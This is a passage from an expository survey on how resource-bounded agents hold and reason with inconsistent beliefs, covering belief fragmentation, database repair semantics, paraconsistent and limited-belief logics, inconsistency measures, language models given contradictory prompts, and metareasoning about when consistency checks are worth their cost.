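- **Harmonic Parts:** If the agent has a view on a question, its view on any smaller question contained in it is exactly what the larger view implies.
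- **Non-Absurdity:** The agent has no single view that rules out every possible world.

These conditions forbid an agent from believing both that Jill and Jack are over 21 and that Jane and Jill are under 18, because the two beliefs contradict each other about Jill's age. But the conditions allow the three beliefs about the party. The belief that exactly one of Ann and Bob went doesn't imply anything about Bob alone, and neither does the belief about Bob and Carl, so the two beliefs don't conflict about Bob. The same is true of the other pairs of beliefs. The conflict appears only when the agent asks which of the three people went, because the three beliefs together rule out all eight possible combinations.

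The conditions also allow Lewis's three beliefs if each answers a different question: which way the street runs, which way the railway runs, and whether the two are parallel. But they rule out Lewis's description of his mind, in which one fragment implied that the railway ran east-west and another that it ran north-south.

As with credences, agreement on the overlaps guarantees that beliefs about yes-or-no facts are consistent if the questions form a tree. The party questions form a loop, so the guarantee does not apply to them. An agent with views on every question would be consistent, but a question about n independent yes-or-no facts has 2ⁿ complete answers. Hoek's agent therefore saves computation by not asking large questions.

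Asking a new question can be enough to reach a conclusion. In one experiment, people learned that Jack, who is unmarried, is looking at Kate, and that Kate is looking at George, who is married. When asked whether an unmarried person is looking at a married one, 86% said there was not enough information to tell. The answer is yes, because if Kate is married, Jack is looking at a married person, and if she is unmarried, she is looking at George. People who ask whether Kate is married can see this easily.

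### What counts as a compartment?

Critics doubt that fragments correspond to anything in the mind. In *Against fragmentation*, Norby notes that psychologists divide memory into systems, such as one for animals and one for tools, but that beliefs within a single system can come to mind separately. Someone might believe that octopuses have eight legs, that they are not arachnids, and that every eight-legged creature is an arachnid. A picture of an octopus could bring to mind the first two beliefs without the third, even if all three are in the same system.

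Norby also argues that the theory predicts almost nothing. Under the theory, people act on a belief when its fragment is active, but calling a fragment "active" just means that they are acting on the beliefs in it. The weaker claim that people act on each belief in some circumstances does not distinguish believing something from going along with it. For example, a listener may refer to "the man with the gold tooth" to keep a conversation moving, while knowing that the tooth is not gold.

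Elga and Rayo reply that an access table describes what information a person can use, not how the brain stores it. Its situations should be specific enough to cover as much of the person's behaviour as possible, but general enough to form a pattern. This partly answers Norby, because the witness's table predicts whom she will pick from line-ups she has not yet seen. It does not predict how she would describe the man, since the table does not include that situation. Elga and Rayo also require more for belief than information that guides someone in a single situation. The person's table has to predict enough of the behaviour that people associate with the belief, and the listener's table does not.

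If inconsistencies survive because people do not recall the beliefs together, as Cherniak holds, then asking someone to state related beliefs one after another should make those beliefs more consistent. The psychologist W. J. McGuire called this the Socratic effect and designed experiments to test it. Elga and Rayo also cite experiments that found fragmented mental representations in tasks about spatial layouts and predictions. Researchers can use such evidence to identify compartments by what people recall together, which avoids the circularity Norby points out.

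Compartments do not explain every failure of reasoning. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that a bad chess player can have both the rules and the position in mind and still choose the worse move. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from a rival account based on how the mind processes its representations, and the rival account may fit the chess case better. Hoek adds that the number of steps needed to combine beliefs is a poor measure of how hard an inference is. Combining nine axioms of arithmetic takes eight steps whether the goal is to prove that the order of multiplication does not matter or to prove Fermat's last theorem.

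### Does fragmentation excuse mistakes?

Elga and Rayo take one example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Juliet argues sincerely that people of different races are equally intelligent, but when she helps hire an office manager, black applicants seem less capable to her even when they are not. An access table describes this division accurately without justifying it.

Cherniak's argument does not justify it either. He shows that a large memory needs some compartments, but not that people have the right ones, and he applies a higher standard to beliefs that a person is considering together. He does suggest that an action that seems irrational on its own can be a drawback of an otherwise good way of managing memory. That defends how Smith's memory is arranged better than it defends his decision to hold a match near a gasoline tank, when a moment's thought about the danger could have saved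 his life.

### Compartments in knowledge bases

Engineers divide large stores of knowledge for similar reasons. Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to give computers common sense, sorts its statements into local contexts called microtheories. One microtheory can state that there are no vampires, while another, about a novel, states that Dracula is a vampire. To answer a question, Cyc uses only the relevant microtheory and the more general ones it inherits from, so the program searches fewer statements and does not combine the two claims.

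A program can also find conflicts between compartments without merging them. In 2000 Eyal Amir and Sheila McIlraith published a method that arranges compartments in a tree and passes conclusions between neighbours. In the party example, the program would pass the belief about Ann and Bob to the compartment for Bob and Carl, and infer there that Ann and Carl did the same thing. It would then pass that conclusion to the third compartment, where it contradicts the belief that exactly one of them went. The method finds every conflict in beliefs built from yes-or-no sentences, but the work can grow exponentially with the number of sentences it handles in one compartment. It therefore saves the most work when compartments have little in common.

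Kaplan and Schubert model what a believer can retrieve with a "belief machine" with two operations. TELL gives the machine a new sentence, and ASK returns yes or no in finite time. An agent believes exactly the sentences for which ASK returns yes. This fits how people talk about belief. Most would say they already knew that 12 is not prime but had to work out whether 97 is.

To simulate another agent, an observer tells a fresh copy of the machine what that agent is known to believe, then asks whether it also believes some other sentence. A yes is reliable if the machine meets three conditions. One is that the order in which it learns sentences makes no difference, as long as it accepts each one without giving up any others. If a person's memory stores each new belief with whatever they were thinking about at the time, it could violate this condition. To predict that person's inferences, an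 observer might need to know when they learned each belief as well as what they believe.

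## Reasoning from inconsistent information without repairing it

Compartments keep conflicting beliefs apart, but an agent sometimes has to use information it knows is inconsistent. For example, a payroll office with two salaries on file for one employee still has to pay everyone, even if it doesn't know which entry is wrong or isn't allowed to change either. Classical logic doesn't help here, because it allows any conclusion to follow from a contradiction.

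### How a contradiction implies everything

Suppose a company's records imply both that Smith earns 5,000 a month and that Smith does not. Three steps are then enough to prove that the company is bankrupt:

1. Smith earns 5,000, so either Smith earns 5,000 or the company is bankrupt.
2. Smith does not earn 5,000.
3. Therefore, the company is bankrupt.

The first step is valid because "A or B" is true whenever A is. The last step uses disjunctive syllogism, the rule that B follows from "A or B" and "not A". The same steps would prove that the company is not bankrupt. Logicians call the principle that any statement follows from a contradiction the principle of explosion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) traces the argument to William of Soissons in the twelfth century.

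In classical logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, but people do not reason this way. Niels Bohr's theory of the atom held that electrons orbit the nucleus without radiating energy, but it also included Maxwell's equations, which imply that orbiting electrons must radiate. Physicists did not infer whatever they liked about electrons from this contradiction. Jago argues in *Belief and Bounded Rationality* that people's judgments commit them to consequences they may never work out, but that contradictory judgments should not commit anyone to every conclusion.

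Removing each contradiction as it turns up does not fully solve the problem, because by Church's theorem no algorithm can determine in every case whether the remaining first-order sentences are consistent.

### Answers that hold in every repair

In *Consistent query answers in inconsistent databases*, Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki (1999) proposed leaving the database as it is and changing what counts as an answer. An answer is safe if it holds in every repair, where a repair is a consistent database that differs from the original by a minimal set of changes. If the rules only forbid certain rows from appearing together, a repair is what remains after deleting rows until the database is consistent and restoring any deleted row would break a rule.

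Their later paper *Answer Sets for Consistent Query Answering in Inconsistent Databases* gives the example of a table that lists Smith's salary as both 5,000 and 8,000, Jones's as 3,000 and Stone's as 7,000. Each person is supposed to have one salary, so there are two repairs, one for each of Smith's salaries. The salaries of Jones and Stone are safe answers because they are the same in both repairs. Neither of Smith's salaries is a safe answer, but "Smith earns more than 4,000" is.

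As in belief revision, the number of repairs can grow exponentially with the number of conflicts. Arenas and colleagues avoid listing the repairs by rewriting the question. A request for every name and salary becomes a request for every name and salary where the table has no other salary for that name. An ordinary search of the original table returns exactly the safe answers. This method misses some safe answers to other questions, such as whether Smith earns anything at all. For those, they write a logic program that keeps every row unless it breaks a rule, and whose solutions are the repairs.

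New data can also make a safe answer unsafe. For example, 3,000 would no longer be safe if a second salary for Jones were added. In classical logic, by contrast, adding premises never removes a conclusion.

Wijsen (2019), in *Foundations of Query Answering on Inconsistent Databases*, explains that some questions can be rewritten as a single database query that finds the safe answers, but that for others finding them is coNP-complete, even if the only rules are keys. A key is a set of columns that must identify a row uniquely, as the name does in the salary table.

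One of Wijsen's hard questions is just whether two tables contain a matching pair of rows, but it can encode SAT. The first table lists every basic sentence twice, once as true and once as false. Its key allows only one row per sentence, so each repair gives every sentence a single truth value. The second table lists the sentences in each clause, each with the truth value that would make its literal false. Its key allows only one row per clause, so each repair keeps one sentence from each clause. A match means that the sentence kept for some clause has the value that makes its literal false. If a repair has no match, its truth values satisfy every clause, so "there is a match" is a safe answer exactly when the clauses are inconsistent. This encoding requires the sentences in each clause to be either all negated or all unnegated, but SAT is still NP-complete with that restriction.

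An agent might also want to know how many repairs support an answer, for example that half of them give Smith 8,000. According to *Exact and Approximate Counting of Database Repairs* (2021), when each table has one key and the question mentions each table at most once, counting these repairs either takes polynomial time or is #P-complete, depending on the question.

### Three standards for knowledge bases

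A knowledge base combines facts about individuals with general rules, such as "every manager is an employee". Description logics are languages that restrict the form of these rules to keep reasoning manageable. When a knowledge base is inconsistent, researchers usually assume that the rules are correct and the errors are in the facts, so a repair removes only facts.

Domenico Lembo and his colleagues introduced two standards for answers in 2010. Under the AR semantics, an answer must follow from every repair, which is also what Arenas and colleagues require. Under the IAR semantics, it must follow from the facts that all repairs share. In 2013 Meghyn Bienvenu and Riccardo Rosati added the brave semantics, under which an answer need only follow from one repair. *Querying and Repairing Inconsistent Prioritized Knowledge Bases* (2020) notes that every IAR answer is also an AR answer, and every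 AR answer is also a brave one.

| Answer | IAR | AR | Brave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones earns 3,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smith earns more than 4,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Smith earns 8,000 | No | No | Yes |
| Smith earns both 5,000 and 8,000 | No | No | No |

IAR loses any answer that different repairs support with different facts. Neither of Smith's rows is in the part common to all repairs, so IAR cannot establish that Smith has a salary. The brave semantics keeps these answers, but it also accepts 5,000 and 8,000 separately as Smith's salary, and an agent that combined them would have a contradiction again.

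The next table shows how hard it is to decide whether an individual belongs to a category, such as whether Smith is an employee. The AR and brave results are from *ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* (2026) and cover two widely used description logics.

| Semantics | DL-Lite | EL⊥ |
|---|---|---|
| IAR | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| AR | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
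| Brave | Polynomial | NP-complete |

In DL-Lite, each rule has only one condition, so a minimal conflict never involves more than two facts. To find the common part of all repairs, a program can drop every fact that conflicts with another. For a brave answer, it needs only one fact that does not contradict the rules by itself and leads to the conclusion through a chain of rules. AR is harder because the program must consider how the choices in different conflicts combine. Rules in EL⊥ can have several conditions joined with "and", so conflicts can involve many facts, and all three standards require a search.

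With DL-Lite, an agent can run the two fast checks, IAR and brave, first. An answer that holds under IAR also holds under AR, and one that fails under the brave semantics also fails under AR. In the salary example, only the two middle rows would need the slower AR check.

The fast check for IAR no longer works if the agent prefers some facts to others, for example because they are more recent. *A Rule-Based Approach to Specifying Preferences over Conflicting Facts* (2025) describes a way to write rules for such preferences, and reports that IAR is coNP-hard under two common methods of selecting the best repairs from these preferences. A third method rejects a repair if removing some of its facts and adding others gives a consistent set, and each removed fact is less preferred than one of the added facts. *Using ASP(Q) to Handle Inconsistent Prioritized Data* (2026) places AR and IAR under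 this third method at Π₂ᵖ, the same level as cautious belief revision.

The grounded semantics requires less computation. The agent accepts every fact that conflicts only with less preferred facts, drops those less preferred facts, and repeats these steps with what remains. This takes polynomial time when each conflict involves two facts. Every answer the grounded semantics gives is also an IAR answer, but it may miss some IAR answers.

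### Logics with more than two truth values

A logic is paraconsistent if it blocks explosion. In the 1970s the logician Nuel Belnap proposed one for a computer that receives reports from several sources. A sentence has the value true if the computer has been told only that it is true, false if told only that it is false, both if told each, and neither if told nothing about it. Negation swaps true and false and leaves the other two values unchanged. The tables show the values of "A and B" and "A or B", with A on the left and B along the top.

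| and | True | Both | Neither | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True** | True | Both | Neither | False |
| **Both** | Both | Both | False | False |
| **Neither** | Neither | False | Neither | False |
| **False** | False | False | False | False |

| or | True | Both | Neither | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True** | True | True | True | True |
| **Both** | True | Both | True | Both |
| **Neither** | True | True | Neither | Neither |
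| **False** | True | Both | Neither | False |

Graham Priest's logic of paradox (LP), from 1979, uses the same truth tables without the value "neither". Priest believes that some contradictions are true, but an agent can use LP without sharing this view if it treats "both" as a record of conflicting evidence.

In both logics, an inference is valid if the conclusion is true, or both true and false, whenever every premise is. Suppose "Smith earns 5,000" is both true and false, and "the company is bankrupt" is only false. Then the premises "Smith earns 5,000 or the company is bankrupt" and "Smith does not earn 5,000" are each both true and false, but the conclusion "the company is bankrupt" is only false. Disjunctive syllogism is therefore invalid, which blocks the proof at its third step. Modus ponens, the rule that B follows from A and "if A then B", fails for the same reason if "if A then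 B" means "not A or B".

An agent that gives up these rules loses important inferences. If it knows that Ann took the train or the bus, and that she did not take the train, it can no longer conclude that she took the bus, even if it has no conflicting information about Ann. Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens pioneered, allow such inferences until a contradiction shows up. Suppose an agent holds the four inconsistent beliefs in the train example and also believes that either the contract lapses or Ann gets a bonus. Because it believes the contract does not lapse, it infers that she gets the bonus. It then works forward from the late train and infers that the contract does lapse. The first inference relied on the information about the contract being consistent, so the agent withdraws it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an agent can therefore gain and lose conclusions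 even when it receives no new information.

Other paraconsistent logics keep classical reasoning but limit which premises an agent can combine. In 1970 Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed accepting whatever follows from some maximal consistent set of premises, the same idea as the brave semantics. Chunk and Permeate divides a theory into consistent parts and lets only certain conclusions pass between them. It can describe how Leibniz's calculus worked despite treating infinitesimals as both zero and not zero. In calculating the slope of x², the infinitesimal d is not zero in the first part, so (x + d)² − x² can be divided by d to get 2x + d. Only this result passes to the second part, where d is zero and the slope is 2x.

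Repair-based reasoning and four-valued reasoning can give different answers from the same knowledge base. *Queries With Exact Truth Values in Paraconsistent Description Logics* (2024) shows that in Horn description logics, whose rules never have "or" in the conclusion, four-valued reasoning accepts every brave answer (one that follows from at least one repair) and sometimes more. Four-valued reasoning keeps all the facts, so it can combine two that no repair contains together.

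### Why blocking explosion does not make inference cheap

LP has the same tautologies as classical logic, so deciding whether a sentence is a tautology is still coNP-complete. An agent that adopts LP avoids inferring every sentence from a contradiction, but it may need as much computation as it did with classical logic.

To save computation, the agent also has to restrict the form of its beliefs or the number of steps it takes. *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984) distinguishes what an agent believes from everything that follows from it, and uses a logic much like Belnap's for what the agent believes. If the beliefs and the question are both lists of clauses, the agent only has to check that each clause in the question contains all the literals of some clause it believes. With 1,000 beliefs and ten clauses in the question, that takes at most 10,000 comparisons. But rewriting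 arbitrary sentences as clauses can make them exponentially longer, so the method works best when each belief is short.

Levesque's agent may still fail to draw a one-step conclusion from consistent beliefs, because it does not use modus ponens. Liu, Lakemeyer and Levesque (2004) object in *A Logic of Limited Belief for Reasoning with Disjunctive Information* that this kind of logic draws too many conclusions from disjunctions in some cases and too few in others.

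*A Logic of Limited Belief with Introspection Based on Possible Worlds* (Lakemeyer and Levesque, 2026) sorts beliefs into levels by the effort they require. Level 0 is close to Levesque's original check. Each further level adds a round of resolution, a rule that combines two clauses by cancelling a sentence in one against its negation in the other. For example, "p or q" and "not p or q" give q at level 1. At any fixed level, reasoning takes time polynomial in the number of beliefs if each is short. The work still rises steeply with the level, since 1,000 clauses can produce roughly half a million in one round and more than 100 billion in two.

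The train example shows that limiting the number of steps delays explosion but does not prevent it. At level 1, the agent infers from the first two beliefs that Ann misses the meeting, and from the last two that she does not. At level 2, these conclusions cancel each other and leave an empty clause, which implies everything. An agent that stops at level 1 has contradictory beliefs about Ann but can still reason sensibly about other things.

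*Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2015) measures effort by how many times an agent splits a problem into cases. The puzzle about Jack, Kate and George takes one split, on whether Kate is married. With 60 basic sentences, an agent has 120 assumptions to try at level 1 (one split) and about 14,000 pairs of assumptions at level 2, compared with about 10¹⁸ complete combinations. Here too, reasoning is polynomial at any fixed level, and contradictory beliefs imply everything at a high enough level. For the three beliefs about who went to the party, level 1 is enough, because assuming that Ann went leads to a contradiction and so does assuming that she did not.

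Lakemeyer and Levesque prove that requiring an agent's beliefs to be consistent makes reasoning intractable if the agent can also think about its own beliefs. Such an agent can rule out ever believing the negation of anything that follows from its beliefs. One could then test whether a sentence follows by asking the agent, at level 0, whether it rules out believing the negation at level 1. Answering such questions is as hard as full classical inference, which is coNP-complete. Without the requirement, the agent never rules out that it will come to believe a contradiction, and its reasoning stays polynomial at each level. Enforcing consistency therefore takes more computation than tolerating inconsistency in this case, although the result depends on the agent's ability to reason about what it would believe with more effort.

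### Measuring inconsistency in beliefs

An agent that tolerates contradictions may want to count them. For outright beliefs, one measure is the smallest number of consistent groups that together contain all the beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the level of the set (different from the levels of effort above). Another measure is the number of minimal conflicts, which are inconsistent sets that become consistent if any one belief is removed. Two others are the smallest number of basic sentences that must have the value "both" in LP and the smallest number of beliefs the agent would have to drop to be consistent.

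| Beliefs | Groups | Minimal conflicts | Sentences with value "both" | Beliefs to drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain; no rain | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rain; no rain; cold; not cold | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rain; rain and cold; no rain | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Smith earns only 5,000; only 8,000; only 9,000 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The number of groups is the same for the first three sets, although the second contains two unrelated contradictions. Counting minimal conflicts gives the third set the same score as the second, even though dropping "no rain" would make the third consistent.

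The agent can tell from any of these numbers whether its beliefs are consistent, so computing any of them is at least as hard as SAT. Finding out whether three groups are enough is hard even when every conflict is between two beliefs, because it amounts to deciding whether a network can be coloured with three colours. The agent can compute every measure except the number of minimal conflicts by binary search. With 1,000 basic sentences, for example, it needs to ask about ten NP questions such as "are k sentences with the value 'both' enough?" Minimal conflicts are harder to count because there may be many of them, up to 184,756 among 20 beliefs. But in a database whose only rules are keys, a program can count them quickly by sorting the rows and comparing those with the same key.

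### Language models and contradictory information

Language models often receive contradictory information in their prompts. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models contradictory statements about the positions of objects on a fictional map and asked them either to infer how two of the objects were related or to point out the inconsistency. Across 380 cases, GPT-4o detected the contradiction 15% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 58%, and o4-mini 99%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 therefore needed some other safeguard against drawing conclusions from contradictory premises.

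A language model's knowledge can also be contradictory. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, 2025) connects a language model to a paraconsistent reasoner based on Belnap's computer. Whenever the reasoner needs the value of a basic sentence, it prompts the model both to verify the sentence and to refute it. If the model does both, the value is "both", and if it can do neither, the value is "neither". The reasoner handles all the logical steps itself, so contradictory answers from the model about one subject do not lead to arbitrary conclusions about another.

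Allen proves that this arrangement preserves the soundness and completeness of the underlying logic, and demonstrates it with a prototype. The guarantee covers the inferences but not the model's answers. If the model confidently verifies a false sentence and fails to refute it, the reasoner will treat the sentence as simply true. The method also adds computation, since a proof that uses 60 basic sentences requires 120 judgments from the model on top of the logical search.

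## Deciding when a consistency check is worth its cost

An agent that can tolerate some inconsistency still has to decide how much effort to put into looking for it. Checking takes time that the agent could use for something else, and many checks find nothing. An agent can decide by metareasoning, which is reasoning about which computations are worth doing. It then treats a check like any other action that uses resources and has an uncertain result.

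### The value of a computation

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary rationality from a kind that accounts for the cost of deliberation. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald quantified this idea in the early 1990s. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) explains that the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it performs the computation and then continues as well as possible, minus the cost. When no available computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

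A check has value only if its result could change what the agent does. Take again the agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, which can estimate the chance of rain as either 0.6 or 0.5. Suppose it thinks the two estimates are equally likely to be right and can find out which is right by going over its evidence again. Taking the heavy umbrella is worth 4.5, and so is leaving it at home if the agent uses the average estimate of 0.55. If the agent settles on 0.6, it takes the umbrella and gets 4.5, and if it settles on 0.5, it leaves the umbrella and gets 5. The average is 4.75, so going over the evidence is worthwhile if doing so loses the agent less than 0.25. With the light umbrella, worth 7, the agent would take it in both cases, so going over the evidence is worth nothing.

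In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler describes a related principle, sometimes named after Good, that a rational agent never turns down free information, because at worst the information makes no difference. When learning has a cost, the agent has to weigh that cost against the quality of its choice.

### When a check pays

Suppose a check costs c and finds a conflict with probability p, and a repair costing r then prevents a loss of L, which is the total over all the decisions the conflict would have affected. The check pays when

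p(L − r) > c

If c is 1, r is 20 and L is 100, the expected gain is 80p, so the check is worth running when p is above 0.0125. The table shows how the result changes with the circumstances.

| Case | p | L | c | Expected gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict unlikely | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Conflict twice as likely | 0.02 | 100 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Twice as much at stake | 0.01 | 200 | 1 | 0.8 |
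| Check half as expensive | 0.01 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Once the agent has found a conflict, c is already spent, so it should compare only L and r. If r is greater than L, the agent should leave the conflict alone, and if that is true of every conflict a check could find, the check is pointless. *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (Doyle, 1992) likewise says that an agent may be rational to keep an inconsistency it could remove, if detecting or removing it would take too long.

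The formula implies that an agent should check beliefs that bear on high-stakes or irreversible decisions. It should also check beliefs it will use many times, since a conflict that loses 2 in each of 50 decisions loses as much as one that loses 100 in a single decision. Checks are also useful where conflicts are likely. Doyle mentions information from several authorities and default rules from overlapping theories, so a good time to check is when the agent merges two sources. The agent can delay checking beliefs it may never use. If it receives 1,000 new entries and will use only 50 of them, checking each entry at its first use takes 50 checks instead of 1,000.

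The agent often doesn't know c in advance, because consistency checks can take far longer on some inputs than on others. Suppose a check costs 1 in nine cases out of ten and 1,000 in the tenth. Running every check to the end costs about 101 on average, far more than the expected gain of 1.6 when p is 0.02. If the agent instead stops each check at a cost of 1, and conflicts are equally common in fast and slow cases, it still finds 90% of them, for an expected gain of 1.44. Checking with a time limit can therefore be worthwhile even when a problem is intractable in the worst case. But this holds only if the fast cases contain at least 62.5% of the conflicts. They may contain fewer, since De Bona and colleagues found that incoherent problems took their solver longer than coherent ones.

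Doyle applies similar reasoning to the choice of repair. Theories of belief revision usually require the agent to give up as little as possible, but there is no logical reason for this. One economic reason is that rederiving a lost belief may take more effort than storing it. It may even be better to keep useless beliefs, if finding them would take more effort than the freed storage is worth. However, a rule that only counts how many beliefs change doesn't account for how useful each one is.

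### The best program for the machine

The break-even rule evaluates one check at a time. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) evaluates the agent's whole program instead. It compares four standards, which the table applies to a chess program.

| Standard | What the program has to do |
|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Always play the best move, in time |
| Calculative rationality | Eventually find the move that was best when it started calculating, even if this takes 10⁵⁰ times too long |
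| Metalevel rationality | Spend the time for each move on the most useful calculations, ignoring the time it takes to choose them |
| Bounded optimality | Score as well on average as any program the computer can run |

No program can be perfectly rational except in trivial environments, because calculating takes time. A calculatively rational program, which eventually returns what would have been the best choice when it started, may exist, but it would run out of time in every timed game. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program on that machine achieves higher average utility, weighting each possible environment by its probability. By this definition, a bounded-optimal program always exists. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one must be best. But the number of programs has about 20 million digits,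 so finding the best one may be hopeless unless the problem has a helpful structure.

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that sorts letters into bins by reading their postal codes. It has several procedures for reading codes, and the slower ones are more accurate. The machine can run several in turn, and when the next letter arrives it uses the result of the most accurate one that has finished.

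Suppose a machine can read each letter with a fast procedure that takes one second and is right 60% of the time, or a slow one that takes four seconds and is right 90% of the time. A letter left unread when the next one arrives counts as a failure. If the machine always has exactly four seconds, it should run only the slow procedure. Russell and Subramanian prove that one procedure is always enough when the deadline is known, and also when there is no deadline but each second of delay lowers the value of the answer by a fixed amount. If the next letter is instead equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten seconds, either procedure alone succeeds 54% of the time. Running the fast one and then the slow one succeeds 69% of the time, because the machine has an answer after one second and a more reliable one after five.

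In the simulations, the machine did best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the best sequence of procedures scored about 7% higher than the best single procedure on the same hardware. The advantage was larger when the gaps between letters varied more.

Strict bounded optimality depends on small details of the machine, so Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker, asymptotic version. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it performs at least as well in the worst case as any other program on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. The factor must be the same for every program it is compared with. Complexity theory similarly ignores constant factors in running time.

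The weaker standard allows one program to handle many kinds of deadline. The program runs a procedure suited to a deadline of one second, then others suited to two, four, eight and so on, and keeps the best result. If the deadline arrives after ten seconds, a machine four times as fast has done 40 seconds' worth of work. The procedures for one, two, four, eight and 16 seconds need only 31 seconds' worth in total, so the machine has finished a procedure designed for more than ten seconds. An agent that doesn't know how long it has could schedule consistency checks the same way, doubling the time limit with each attempt.

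### Why the best program may contain no check

In Russell and Subramanian's definition, utility depends on what happens in the world. Logical reasoning and consistent beliefs add to a program's utility only if they lead to better results. A consistency check takes time and memory, so if no check would improve results enough to make up for this in the agent's environment, the best program doesn't include one. A check may also be unhelpful because the designer has already removed the likely conflicts, or because the program does better with incoherent rules, as the car buyer did.

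In the mail sorter, for example, the two procedures may read different codes on the same letter, but the machine never compares them because it uses the code from the more accurate procedure. No program that runs a list of procedures in this way can do better. A more flexible program might do better by comparing the two codes and rejecting the letter if they differ, since disagreement suggests that the address is hard to read. Whether the best program includes a check therefore depends on which programs the machine can run as well as on the environment.

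Doyle's distinction between explicitly and implicitly rational choices helps explain why a program without a check can be rational. An agent chooses explicitly when it calculates and compares its options, and implicitly when it follows a rule that happens to pick the best one. Soldiers who dive to the ground whenever they hear a shell lose little if it is far away, while those who stop to work out whether it is dangerous may die. Similarly, an agent that follows a rule such as "check every payment above $10,000 against the contract" can get most of the benefit of the break-even calculation without doing it.

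### The regress objection

To use the break-even rule, an agent has to estimate p, L, r and c, which takes computation. Deciding whether the estimates are worth making also takes computation, so the agent faces the same endless series of decisions as the person saving for retirement.

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, state the objection formally. Let U be the utility of a policy and C the cost of evaluating it. An agent that maximizes U − C instead of U faces another maximization problem of the same kind, which is typically harder and has its own cost that the agent has left out. They conclude that an agent can use metareasoning but can never fully account for the cost of its own reasoning.

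One reply is to look for the limit of the series of decision problems. Thorstad describes a 1991 model by the economist Barton Lipman in which the series converges to a problem that includes every option for acting and deliberating, though usually only after uncountably many steps. Philippe Mongin found in 2000 that a solution of this kind exists only if the agent's deliberation always leads to the same action, whatever the state of the world, which means the agent would ignore its evidence.

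The philosopher Jon Elster proposed that the agent stop deliberating at some level and accept an option that is good enough. Thorstad objects that this doesn't end the regress, because the agent still has to decide what counts as good enough and what order to consider the options in, and it can deliberate about both.

Thorstad, who evaluates reasoning processes separately from their results, also treats each level of the regress as a separate problem, which can have an answer even if nobody has solved all the levels together. An agent faces only the levels at which it can act. If it could deliberate at the twelfth level, it would probably do best not to.

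Doyle observes that less and less information is available at higher levels, so most systems rely on good default choices at the first or second level. The break-even example shows why relying on defaults often loses little. If the agent knows that p is either 0.01 or 0.02, the worst it can do is skip a check that would have gained 0.6 on average. Neither finding out which value is right nor deciding whether to find out can therefore be worth more than 0.6. When L is in the millions, misjudging p can lose much more, but then the check is usually worth running without a careful estimate of p.

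Bounded optimality avoids the regress in a different way. If a program includes metareasoning, the time this takes already counts against its performance. The difficulty moves to the designer, who has to find a good program in limited time, but only has to do this once, while the program may make millions of decisions. Design that takes 10,000 units of work adds only 0.01 units to each of a million decisions. This is the most useful reply for an agent that someone builds, but it doesn't help an agent that has to choose its own methods as it goes along.

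### Choosing what to think about can be intractable

Even one level of metareasoning can take too much computation. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* studies three problems that most metareasoning systems have to solve in some form.

Suppose a newspaper company can save money by improving its delivery routes in three cities, and it knows exactly how much each hour of computing on each city's routes will save. With five hours, it should spend three on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5. With six hours, it should spend them all on the third city, which saves 4. The extra hour changes the whole plan because computing on the third city's routes saves money only after many hours. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that dividing the time optimally is NP-complete. If each additional hour spent on a city always saved less than the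 one before, the company could find the best division in polynomial time by giving each hour to the city where it would save the most.

Their other example is a robot that can dig at one of three sites. It gets 5 for gold, 3 for silver, 2 for copper, nothing for an empty site and 1 for not digging. It has time to test only two sites. It should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold next, because finding copper could no longer change its choice. If it finds no silver, it should test for copper. Choosing such tests is NP-hard, even if each option needs at most one test and each test has only two possible results. Choosing tests to identify the state of the world is harder still, at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

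If an agent has an hour for consistency checks and knows how long each check takes and how much it would gain, choosing the best set is the knapsack problem. This problem is NP-hard, but fast methods can find a set whose total gain is as close to the maximum as the agent likes. If there is no time limit but each minute of checking loses a fixed amount of value, and the checks look for unrelated conflicts, the agent can apply the break-even rule to each check separately.

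*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) considers an agent that can either act on its current plan or pause to improve it while the world changes, like a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. Lin proves that deciding when to pause is at most polynomially harder than running the planning algorithm to the end. However, the method used in the proof runs the algorithm to the end and records each step before deciding which steps were worthwhile, so it doesn't save the agent any planning.

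Practical methods approximate the value of a computation. A myopic agent, for example, estimates it as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards. This is fast, but it undervalues computations that are useful only in combination. Halpern and colleagues give the example of a secret worth $1 million in a safe with a 40-digit binary combination. The first 20 digits reveal nothing about the secret, so a myopic agent would pay nothing for them. But at one attempt a second, knowing them cuts the time needed to try every possible combination from about 35,000 years to 12 days. A myopic agent can undervalue consistency checks in the same way, since it finds the conflict among the four beliefs about the train only if it considers all four.

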